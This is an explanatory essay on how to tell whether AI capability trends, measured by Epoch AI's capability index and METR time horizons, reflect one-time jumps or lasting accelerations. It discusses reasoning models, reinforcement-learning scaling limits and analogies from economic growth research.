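# Telling one-time jumps from lasting increases in the rate of AI progress

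## Two ways a capability trend can rise above its old line

AI capability trends show AI models' test scores by release date. Analysts usually keep only the models that scored higher than every earlier model on release (the record-setting series), draw a straight line through their scores and extend it to forecast future scores. This method stopped working during 2024, when the best models began to score above the old line. They have stayed above it since.

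Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI later analysed data from September 2026, sorting the models by type instead of by date. It found a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

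Faster growth over a period of years could have two explanations. Developers may have found something that raised the capabilities of new models once, by a fixed amount, after which progress continued at its old rate. Or the rate itself may have increased. Either would put today's scores above the old trend line, but the gap would keep growing only if the rate had increased.

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The line that Epoch AI later drew through the reasoning models starts at 137.3 points on 12 September of that year. If those first models were a one-time gain and progress went back to 6 points a year, the best score on 1 January 2027 would be about 151. If progress instead continued at 14 points a year, the best score would be about 170. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the length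 of task that models can complete. The 19-point gap would then be nearly four doublings, or more than a tenfold difference in task length.

Later scores ruled out the slow path. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 by June 2026. But the scores from late 2024 could not have ruled it out. After three months the two paths were only 2 points apart, while the uncertainty range for the score of o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, was 5 points wide. Anyone looking at a new jump in the scores faces the same problem.

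### Six shapes

Let y be the score, t the time in years and T the break date, when the trend changes. Let a be the score at time zero and b the old slope in points per year. The variable s is 0 before T and 1 from T onward, and u is the number of years since T, or 0 before T. J is the size of a jump, d the extra slope, L the length in years of a temporary speed-up and g the rate at which a compounding slope grows.

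| Shape | Equation | On a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Constant slope | y = a + bt | One straight line throughout |
| Jump (level shift) | y = a + bt + Js | A step up at T, then a line parallel to the old one |
| Slope change | y = a + bt + du | A bend at T with no gap, then a steeper line that stays steeper |
| Jump and slope change together | y = a + bt + Js + du | A step up at T, then a steeper line |
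| Temporary speed-up | y = a + bt + d × min(u, L) | A ramp that joins two parallel lines, the later one higher by d × L |
| Compounding | y = a + b(t − u) + (b/g)(e^(gu) − 1) | A curve that leaves the old line smoothly at T and keeps getting steeper |

In the compounding equation, the slope after T is b × e^(gu), so it grows by the same percentage every year. Each point gained since T adds g to the yearly slope, so each gain speeds up the next. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes several curves that bend upward among its candidates: a quadratic, whose slope rises by a fixed amount each year; an exponential, whose slope rises by a fixed percentage; and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

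Suppose the score is 130 on the break date and the old slope is 8 points a year. A jump adds 7 points at once, a slope change adds 7 points a year, and a temporary speed-up adds 7 points a year for one year only. After one year, all three give 145. After two years, the slope change gives 160 and the other two give 153. The temporary speed-up is hard to classify because it matches the slope change while it lasts and the jump after it ends. Compounding is also hard to identify. If the slope grows by half each year, the score reaches 140 after one year, close to the 138 expected with no change, and 177 after three years, close to the slope change's 175.

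The equation for a slope change has no jump term J. It is also the equation for a hinge fit, in which two straight lines have to meet at the break date. Epoch AI used a hinge fit to get its figures of 8 and 15 points a year, so if part of the rise in 2024 was a jump, it could only show up in the fitted slopes and break date.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark is a poor measure of a long trend, because models much too weak for it all score near 0% and models much too strong all score near 100%. It can only separate models that score between these extremes, and with recent progress, models may pass through that range within a few months. The ECI addresses this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

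The technique is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. If some students sat both an easy exam and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is, so everyone who sat either exam can go on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to AI models. An early model may have scores only on easy benchmarks and a recent one only on hard benchmarks, but models in between have scores on both, so all of them can go on one scale.

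The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's Elo rating and D to the rating of a chess puzzle. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and it follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% as C rises above D and towards 0% as C falls below D.

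Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, has a steepness of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steepness of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range, so a scale that spans years needs many of them.

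A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

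The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 100 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing every α by the same constant. Epoch AI sets the scale by anchoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate of 15 points a year is therefore meaningful only when compared with another rate on the same scale. An increase from 8 to 15 points a year is informative because the ratio of the two rates is the same for any choice of anchors.

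The calculation also does not use release dates or training compute. This is a strength for studying trends, because if the best scores fall close to a straight line over time, the method did not impose that pattern.

The capability score has two weaknesses that matter here. First, Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, so old scores change slightly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.3 in the December 2025 data and 142.7 in the September 2026 data. Second, a single number can't capture everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A model's score therefore depends partly on which benchmarks were used to test it.

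### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures capability in units of time, which are easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Human working time serves the same purpose here as benchmark difficulty does in the ECI.

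In Epoch AI's table of results on METR's original set of tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, o1 (December 2024) of 39 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) of 289 minutes. On a chart in plain minutes, everything before 2024 would lie flat along the bottom, so analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI does so because the logged values rise in nearly a straight line. On a log scale, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so going from 10 minutes to 20 takes up as much height as going from 2 hours to 4.

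Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the logarithmic scale. Write h for the horizon and y = ln h for the plotted value. If a new technique multiplies every later model's horizon by a constant k, then y becomes ln h + ln k, so the line moves up by ln k and keeps its slope. A technique that doubles every horizon raises the line by 0.69 and leaves the doubling time unchanged. On a chart in plain minutes, the same technique adds 10 minutes to a 10-minute horizon and 2 hours to a 2-hour horizon, so the curve is steeper from then on. A reader of that chart could easily mistake the jump for a lasting acceleration.

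A steeper slope on the log chart means a shorter doubling time. Exponential growth in minutes is a straight line on this chart, so a line that curves upward means growth is faster than exponential.

A trend that is straight on one measure is roughly straight on the other. Ho and colleagues fitted a linear relation between capability score and log horizon, which accounted for about 85% of the variation between models. If that relation holds, a jump or slope change in one measure should also appear in the other. But the relation is empirical and might not stay linear. Epoch AI also cautions that a linear ECI scale does not make other things we care about linear in ECI points, so a claim that progress is "constant" or "accelerating" always needs to specify a scale.

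### What a reasoning model is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Until 2024, the leading models mostly answered questions straight away. A reasoning model also gets a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The model learns to write out long reasoning before it answers, trying steps and going back over them. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

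The training works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found faster progress are mostly in those two fields, so the speed-up may be less general than a single index makes it look.

The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, used more computing power on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate in the trend data. The effects may also differ over time, because a developer starts having models write out their reasoning only once but can keep increasing reinforcement learning for years.

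Sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning also takes some judgement. Epoch AI counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven that it names. It counts every later model as reasoning. It calls this a simplification, and it means there is no non-reasoning trend line after February 2025 to compare with.

### Residuals, confidence intervals and BIC

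A fitted line is the straight line that comes closest to a set of points, which nearly always means the line with the smallest total of squared vertical misses. Each miss, called a residual, is the actual score minus the line's value on that date. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is at 141.0 on the day OpenAI released o1, and o1 scored 142.7, so its residual is +1.7. o1-mini scored 136.6 where the line is at 137.3, so its residual is −0.7. Squaring the misses makes o1 count about six times as much as o1-mini in the total. Residuals that scatter above and below zero are ordinary noise, but a long run on the same side suggests that the line has the wrong shape.

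The slopes in Epoch AI's hinge fit would have been slightly different with slightly different data. Epoch AI estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and refitting each time. Its best estimate of the slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it) was 1.85, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The procedure behind such an interval would capture the true value in nine out of ten repetitions. This interval excludes 1, which is evidence against an unchanged slope, but it is consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling.

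An interval of this kind is calculated on the assumption that the fitted shape is correct. The interval for the break date ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending weeks before the first reasoning model came out. The change may have begun before that release, or a hinge may be the wrong shape, in which case the interval doesn't reliably show when the change happened.

More flexible shapes always fit at least as well as the simpler shapes they contain, so a better fit alone proves little. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each parameter, that is, for each number that the fit is free to choose. For a least-squares fit:

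BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS the sum of the squared residuals and k the number of parameters. A lower score is better. Epoch AI had 17 record-setting models, so each extra parameter added ln 17, or about 2.8, to the score. A single straight line has two parameters and the hinge fit has four: a starting level, two slopes and a break date. The two extra parameters therefore added 5.7 to the hinge's score. The hinge still scored better, at 47.0 against 50.4 for the straight line, which means its sum of squared residuals was roughly 40% smaller.

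Epoch AI translates that gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who started with even odds between the two shapes should now favour the hinge by 5.7 to 1. When it repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled datasets, the hinge had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. These results are decent evidence against a constant slope, but they give no reason to prefer a slope change over a jump, because BIC compares only the models an analyst fits, and Epoch AI did not fit a jump.

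## What should happen after a jump, a steeper slope or a compounding gain

Subtracting the old trend line from the later scores makes the shapes easier to compare. What remains is the gap: the number of points by which the best models beat the score that the old trend would have given them. With u for the years since the break, as in the table of equations above, the gap is

- J after a jump, however long one waits;
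- d × u after a slope change, so twice the time gives twice the gap;
- d × u during a temporary speed-up, and d × L ever after;
- (b/g)(e^(gu) − 1) − bu under compounding.

For small u, the compounding gap is close to bgu²/2, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the gap. Later, doubling the time more than quadruples it.

The shapes also differ in their yearly gains. A jump adds J to the gain in the first year after the break, and later gains return to b points a year. After a slope change, the gain is b + d points every year. Under compounding, each year's gain is e^g times the previous year's.

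Checking the yearly gains as well as the gap is useful, because the gap depends on extending the old line. If an analyst underestimates the old slope by 1 point a year, a false gap reaches 3 points after three years. It grows in proportion to time, just as it would after a real slope change. In the yearly gains, the same mistake stays at 1 point.

### Where a jump and a steeper slope cross

These examples use made-up round numbers, with an old rate of 7 points a year. In one case, a jump adds 5 points and the old rate resumes. In another, the rate doubles to 14 without a jump. The table also includes a speed-up that lasts only one year, and a compounding case in which the rate starts at 14 and grows by 50% a year.

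| Hypothetical case | Gap after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 5, then 7 a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 a year from the break | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 14 a year for one year, then 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 a year at first, growing by 50% a year | 4.3 | 10.3 | 29.2 | 61.0 | 17.3 | 25.9 | 38.8 |

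On the break date, the path with the jump is 5 points ahead. The steeper path gains 7 points a year on it, so the two meet after 5/7 of a year, or about eight and a half months, when both are 10 points above the score on the break date. A model released that day with exactly that score wouldn't help us choose between the two paths. It would also fit many mixtures of a jump and a steeper slope, such as a jump of 2.5 points with an extra slope of 3.5 points a year.

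Scores from around that date are not much better for telling the two paths apart. Between about four and thirteen months after the break, the paths are at most 2.5 points apart, and the uncertainty on a single ECI score is often that large. Scores from the first few weeks would separate them, but only if the analyst already knew the break date. A slope of 14 that began eight and a half months earlier would also put scores 5 points above the old line on the supposed break date, without a jump.

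The paths differ in the gain from one score to a later one. If each score is typically off by 1.5 points, the difference between two of them is typically off by about 2.1 (1.5 times the square root of 2). Over six months the steeper path gains 3.5 points more than the other, which is hardly more than this error. Over eighteen months it gains 10.5 points more than the other.

Compounding takes even longer to show. If the rate starts at 14 points a year and grows by 50% a year, the total gain after u years is 14 × (1.5^u − 1) / ln 1.5. After six months the gain is 7.8 points, less than 1 point above the 7 from a constant 14 a year. The gap is about 3 points after a year (17.3 against 14) and about 15 points after two years.

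Even that assumes the analyst knows the starting rate, which is rarely true. A line fitted to the whole period would have a slope between the early and late rates. A rate that climbs evenly from 10 to 20 points a year over two years produces the same total gain as a constant 15 points a year, and the two paths are never more than 2.5 points apart. A straight line that fits well is therefore weak evidence against mild compounding.

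### What would cause each shape

Because early scores are such weak evidence of shape, forecasters also argue from causes. The simplest cause is a technique that developers adopt once and then keep. If it adds about the same number of points to every later model, the result is a jump. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes o1 this way. A new method let o1 do far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on mathematics and science tests without a lot more training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model).

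The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), traces most of that gain to how long the models reason when they answer. The first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than the models they were built on, but in his example they could make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. In one comparison, Ord credits the longer reasoning with 92% of the improvement. Developers can unlock the ability to use longer reasoning only once, which suggests a jump, but they can then keep lengthening the reasoning if they pay more to run the models, which suggests a longer-lasting effect.

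A jump can also arrive gradually, because the first version of a technique is often crude and developers may need several releases to get its full benefit. A gain of J points that arrives over L years temporarily raises the slope by J/L, and a sudden jump is the case where L is close to zero.

For the slope to increase permanently, something that drives progress has to start growing faster and stay at the higher growth rate. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds q points, and compute grows by a factor of m each year. The slope is then q × log₁₀ m points per year. Raising yearly growth from fourfold to sixteenfold doubles the slope, since log 16 is twice log 4. Doubling compute once and then returning to the old growth rate adds about 0.3q points but doesn't change the slope.

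An input that grows by taking a larger share of some total is especially easy to misread. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI may quickly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, but further scaling after that would require an economic transformation. Suppose a company went from 10% of the world's AI compute to 40% in two years. Its share would double each year, on top of growth in the world's total, and its compute trend would look steeper for as long as that went on. The company couldn't quadruple its share again, because it can't hold more than 100% of the total.

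Compounding would come from AI systems that speed up AI research. The slope keeps rising only if each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, and by enough to make up for discoveries getting harder to find. Tools that make research 30% faster and never improve could raise the slope at most once.

### The argument that reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

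Developers had done very little reinforcement learning on reasoning before o1, so they could increase it much faster than their total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, explains why this could not last. OpenAI had said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly meaning the reinforcement-learning stage alone, and it released o3 four months after o1. At that rate, reinforcement-learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. Reinforcement learning is part of that total, so once it makes up a large share, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

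When this would happen depended on the starting point, which OpenAI had not published, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a guide. This reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had scores close to o1's. Its reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. If reinforcement learning grew a thousandfold a year and the largest training runs grew fourfold, a 170-fold gap would close in about eleven months. Epoch AI itself estimated that the two would probably meet by 2026.

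Charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek show scores on mathematics problems rising roughly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points, r. Scores therefore rise by 3r points a year when compute grows tenfold every four months, and by 0.6r when it grows fourfold a year. Once reinforcement learning caught up and its growth slowed to the fourfold rate, its contribution to the slope would fall by four-fifths, but models would keep the points already gained. This is close to the temporary speed-up in the table, except that the remaining 0.6r a year could leave the later line slightly steeper than the original.

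Ord reaches a similar conclusion from costs. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training (the earlier, text-prediction stage), increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by about 80%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs. Another millionfold increase would cost about a million times as much.

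He also argues that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's charts show that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much of it. Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, after which reinforcement learning would no longer offer gains for little compute.

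The weak point in Ord's argument is the data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he read his slopes off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, at much smaller scales, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. Long reasoning also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (short chunks of text) in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December.

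These objections affect how large the boost was and how long it could last, but they don't remove the limit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fits one formula to both stages of training, finds that as budgets grow, developers should increase reinforcement learning in proportion to pre-training. If they do, reinforcement learning grows at the same rate as pre-training once it has caught up. But the same study finds that pre-training on more data makes scores rise faster with each increase in reinforcement learning. In that case r grows with pre-training, and the slope would drop by less than four-fifths.

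### What happened to the forecast slowdown

Growth in capability scores had not slowed by the middle of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 12.4 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. It rose by another 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is about 15 points a year, although six months is a short period and the scores at both ends are uncertain.

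If progress had returned to the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 155. If it had returned to that rate in December 2025, the best score would have been about 158. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. These scores are very hard to reconcile with the speed-up ending in August. An end in December also fits poorly, but this is less certain because GPT-5.2 Pro's score could be off by 2 points.

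This counts against the early date more than against the argument. Epoch AI said only that progress *may* slow once reinforcement learning caught up. It also allowed that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could stay fast. Ord allowed for one or two more large gains after GPT-5. Outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning still had room to grow in early 2026 or something else had taken over from it, because the scores would look the same in both cases and developers disclose little about how they divide their compute.

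### Level effects and growth effects in economics

Economists have faced this problem for much longer, with far more data. They distinguish a level effect, which puts a country on a higher income path with the same growth rate, from a growth effect, which changes the growth rate. On a chart of log income, a level effect appears as a jump and a growth effect as a change in slope.

In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, a country that starts investing a larger share of its output grows faster only for a while. The extra investment buys more machines, but each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and more machines need replacing every year. Eventually the extra investment only covers the replacements. Growth returns to its old rate, but income stays higher than it would have been, which economists call a level effect. In the 1980s and early 1990s, economists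 built "endogenous growth" models in which a permanent rise in investment or research could raise the growth rate for good.

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, looked for growth effects in the historical record. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5% too high. Yet several things that should have raised growth permanently under endogenous growth models had increased a great deal. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, for example, investment in equipment rose from about 4% of output to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Growth rates in the advanced economies did not rise with it and, if anything, fell.

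Using data from 15 countries, Jones then estimated that a permanent rise in investment affects growth for less than eight years. In the simplest version of the estimate, most of the effect came in the first year, and income ended up about 1% higher for each extra percentage point of output invested.

The test was imprecise even with a century of data. Jones found almost no difference between average growth in 1880–1929 and in 1950–1987, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Average growth was about 1.8% a year, so that comparison alone could not rule out a doubling. His case was stronger because he also knew how the inputs had changed.

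One complication in his results matters a lot for AI. If one rise in investment lifts growth for five to eight years, then investment that keeps rising for 25 years can lift growth the whole time. Anyone who looked only at growth rates then would see a steady, faster trend and could easily mistake it for a permanent change.

Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argues that a long series of level effects added up to steady growth in the United States. Income per person grew at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years, as it would in an economy at its natural long-run rate. But over the same period Americans spent more and more time in education, and a growing share of workers did research, with each increase giving a level effect. Fewer than a quarter of adults had finished high school in 1940, against more than 80% in 1993. Jones attributes more than 80% of US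 growth between 1950 and 1993 to such temporary sources.

The share of time people spend in school and the share of workers who do research can't rise above 100%. When these shares stop rising, growth should gradually fall to a lower rate. This slowdown can't be predicted from the income data alone, because the line is straight during the transition. The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning and the share of the world's compute that one company owns have similar limits. So even if the scores of reasoning models follow a straight line, a transition may still be under way.

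The same paper has a useful equation for the question of compounding. The number of new ideas per year is

new ideas = δ × H^λ × A^φ

where A is the stock of existing ideas, H is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, since researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones: they make research easier if φ is above zero and harder if it is below. Jones takes φ to be less than 1, so with a fixed research effort the percentage growth of A slows down over time.

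Suppose AI systems do the research, and effective research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing H with A and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising. If it equals 1, the rate is constant, and if it is less than 1, the rate falls even though AI does all the work. Whether AI research compounds depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much of the work AI can do. Real research also needs experiments and hardware, which might not grow as fast as A, and that would make compounding harder to achieve.

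### A steady trend may consist of one-time gains

Every technique runs out eventually, so a trend that has lasted for years must already have continued after many techniques ran out. This is a good reason to doubt the argument for a temporary boost, which assumes that nothing will replace reinforcement learning when it runs out.

Suppose developers find a new technique every three months, and each gives a one-time gain of 2 points. No single technique has a lasting effect on the rate of progress, but scores rise by 8 points a year for as long as new techniques keep coming. Given the usual uncertainty in the scores, steps this small would look like a straight line. A critic could correctly show that any one technique would produce no further gains and still be wrong to forecast a slowdown.

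AI has gone through at least one large shift of this kind, from one main source of gains to another. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Ord, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pre-training scaling. Much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pre-training about a millionfold. Reinforcement learning then became a main source of gains. This worries Ord, because he estimates that models learn far less per hour from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. Someone who sees the trend as a series of one-time gains would answer that pre-training also looked hard to replace.

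This view isn't always a reason to expect fast progress. Some people have argued that developers have so far used poor tasks for reinforcement learning, and that good ones will soon produce a leap in capabilities. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, by Ryan Greenblatt, argues against expecting this. If a trend consists of one-time gains, better training tasks may be among the gains it needs to continue at the same rate, and a forecaster who adds their effect to the trend would count them twice.

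The view also doesn't settle which trend should continue. If reinforcement learning had been an ordinary gain, scores would have stayed on the old line. They rose well above it, so gains must have become larger or more frequent. In the example with 2-point techniques, going from 8 points a year to 14 would take a new technique about every seven weeks, or gains of 3.5 points each at the old pace. Anyone who forecasts 14 points a year has to explain why gains will stay that large or frequent. The fact that there has always been another technique doesn't explain this, because it was also true when progress was slower.

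If twenty sources contribute equally to a trend, losing one lowers the slope by 5%, which hardly anyone would notice. Reinforcement learning is a larger source. The 8-point difference between Epoch AI's yearly rates for reasoning and non-reasoning models makes up more than half of the faster rate. That difference includes other changes that came with reasoning models, so it overstates the effect of reinforcement learning alone, but any replacement for it would still have to be large.

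### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be figures on how fast reinforcement-learning compute is growing. Without them, people who expect a slowdown can always say the limit is still ahead, and people who expect the trend to continue can always say a new technique has already replaced the old one. If developers showed that reinforcement learning had caught up with pre-training, both sides would have a date from which to test their predictions. A fall from 14 points a year to about 6 over the following year or two would support the view that the boost was temporary. Gains that stayed near 14 would support a series of replacements or a lasting rise in the growth of inputs.

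A year would be long enough to distinguish the two paths, because they would then be 8 points apart, more than the usual uncertainty in a single score.

Comparing different kinds of test could help sooner. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, progress should have sped up most on the tasks that developers trained for. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. This fits the reinforcement-learning explanation, but the evidence is thin because the test has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. If progress now slowed first on the most heavily trained tasks, that would be a better sign that the boost was ending. If it slowed there but sped up on other tasks, a new source of gains would be more likely.

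People who expect replacement techniques should also name them in advance. After almost any continued rise, people can find some new technique to credit, so these explanations prove little. A forecast that a particular method will add several points to the index within a year could turn out to be wrong, so it would be much stronger evidence if it came true.

If progress is compounding, the yearly gains would have to keep rising while compute grew at the same rate. In the example above, they rose from 17 points to 26 and then 39, so the pattern would be obvious by the third year. Before then, better evidence would come from measurements inside the laboratories showing that each new generation of models shortens the research needed for the next by more than the last generation did. If AI tools gave a large speed-up that stayed the same from one generation to the next, that would point to a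 steeper line.

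## Choosing and cleaning the series before any test

Every test for a jump or a steeper slope starts from a list of dates and scores. To make that list, an analyst must choose a scale, decide which models to include, give each model a date and check that all the scores come from the same test. Any of these choices can bend a straight trend or add a jump to it.

### The choice of scale

The table shows one invented series of models on three scales. The index works like the ECI and rises by 10 points a year, with a jump of 5 points at the end of the second year. The time horizon doubles with every 5 index points. The benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.15.

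| Date | Index | Time horizon (minutes) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 10 | 4.7% |
| 1 year | 140 | 40 | 18.2% |
| 2 years, just before the jump | 150 | 160 | 50.0% |
| 2 years, just after the jump | 155 | 320 | 67.9% |
| 3 years | 165 | 1,280 | 90.5% |
| 4 years | 175 | 5,120 | 97.7% |

Apart from the jump, the index gains 10 points every year. The horizon gains 30 minutes, then 120, 960 and 3,840. The benchmark score gains 13.5 percentage points, then 31.8, 22.6 and 7.2. The same models therefore show steady progress on the index, accelerating progress on the horizon, and progress that speeds up and then slows on the benchmark.

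The jump appears in all three columns as an instant gain. A smooth change of scale can't remove the jump but can change how large it looks. The jump equals half a year of progress on the index, but in minutes it is larger than the gain of the two years before it.

Models come out weeks or months apart, so a jump looks much like a short steep stretch. The wrong scale can also make steady progress look steep. At a steady 15 ECI points a year, for example, models would go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI in less than a year, which would look like a leap to someone who followed only that benchmark.

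The safest approach is to use only the older scores to choose a scale, picking one on which they lie close to a straight line, because someone who has already seen the newest scores can find a scale that straightens almost any bend.

### The objection that capability has no unit

One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability works this way. If a 5-point gain near a score of 130 is a different amount of improvement from a 5-point gain near 150, the ratio between an early slope and a late one means very little.

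Time horizons show the problem most clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. The same update was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The essay finds the first reading absurd, but the measurements don't rule it out.

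The distances between models on the ECI come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. For a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the curve puts a model that scores 88% about 2 units above one that scores 50%, and a model that scores 98% about 2 units higher again. A straight-line rule would make the first gap nearly four times as large as the second. We can't tell from the data which rule is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the curve and the line each accounted for between 86% and 87% of the variation.

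The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem, because even replacing each score with the model's rank hardly changes the chart. Scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. This high correlation is less reassuring for comparing slopes, because a straight line and a line whose slope doubles halfway along have a correlation of about 0.99.

A bigger concern is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If those subjects now count for more in the index, reasoning models' scores would rise faster than their general ability. The newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. Epoch AI's formula can correct for this only if every benchmark follows the same S-shape, but real benchmarks follow it only roughly.

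METR's series may have a similar fault. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer pieces of software work. The share of tasks that models solve starts to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the share would bend upward at that point even if progress were steady. The 2024 bends in the ECI and in time horizons could therefore both come from the same kind of fault, so they may not be the independent evidence they are often taken to be.

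According to the essay, this explanation is far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may look less steep only because most tests used recent models, which score near the ceiling on easy benchmarks. Or the newer benchmarks may really be steeper, and the formula may have corrected for this properly.

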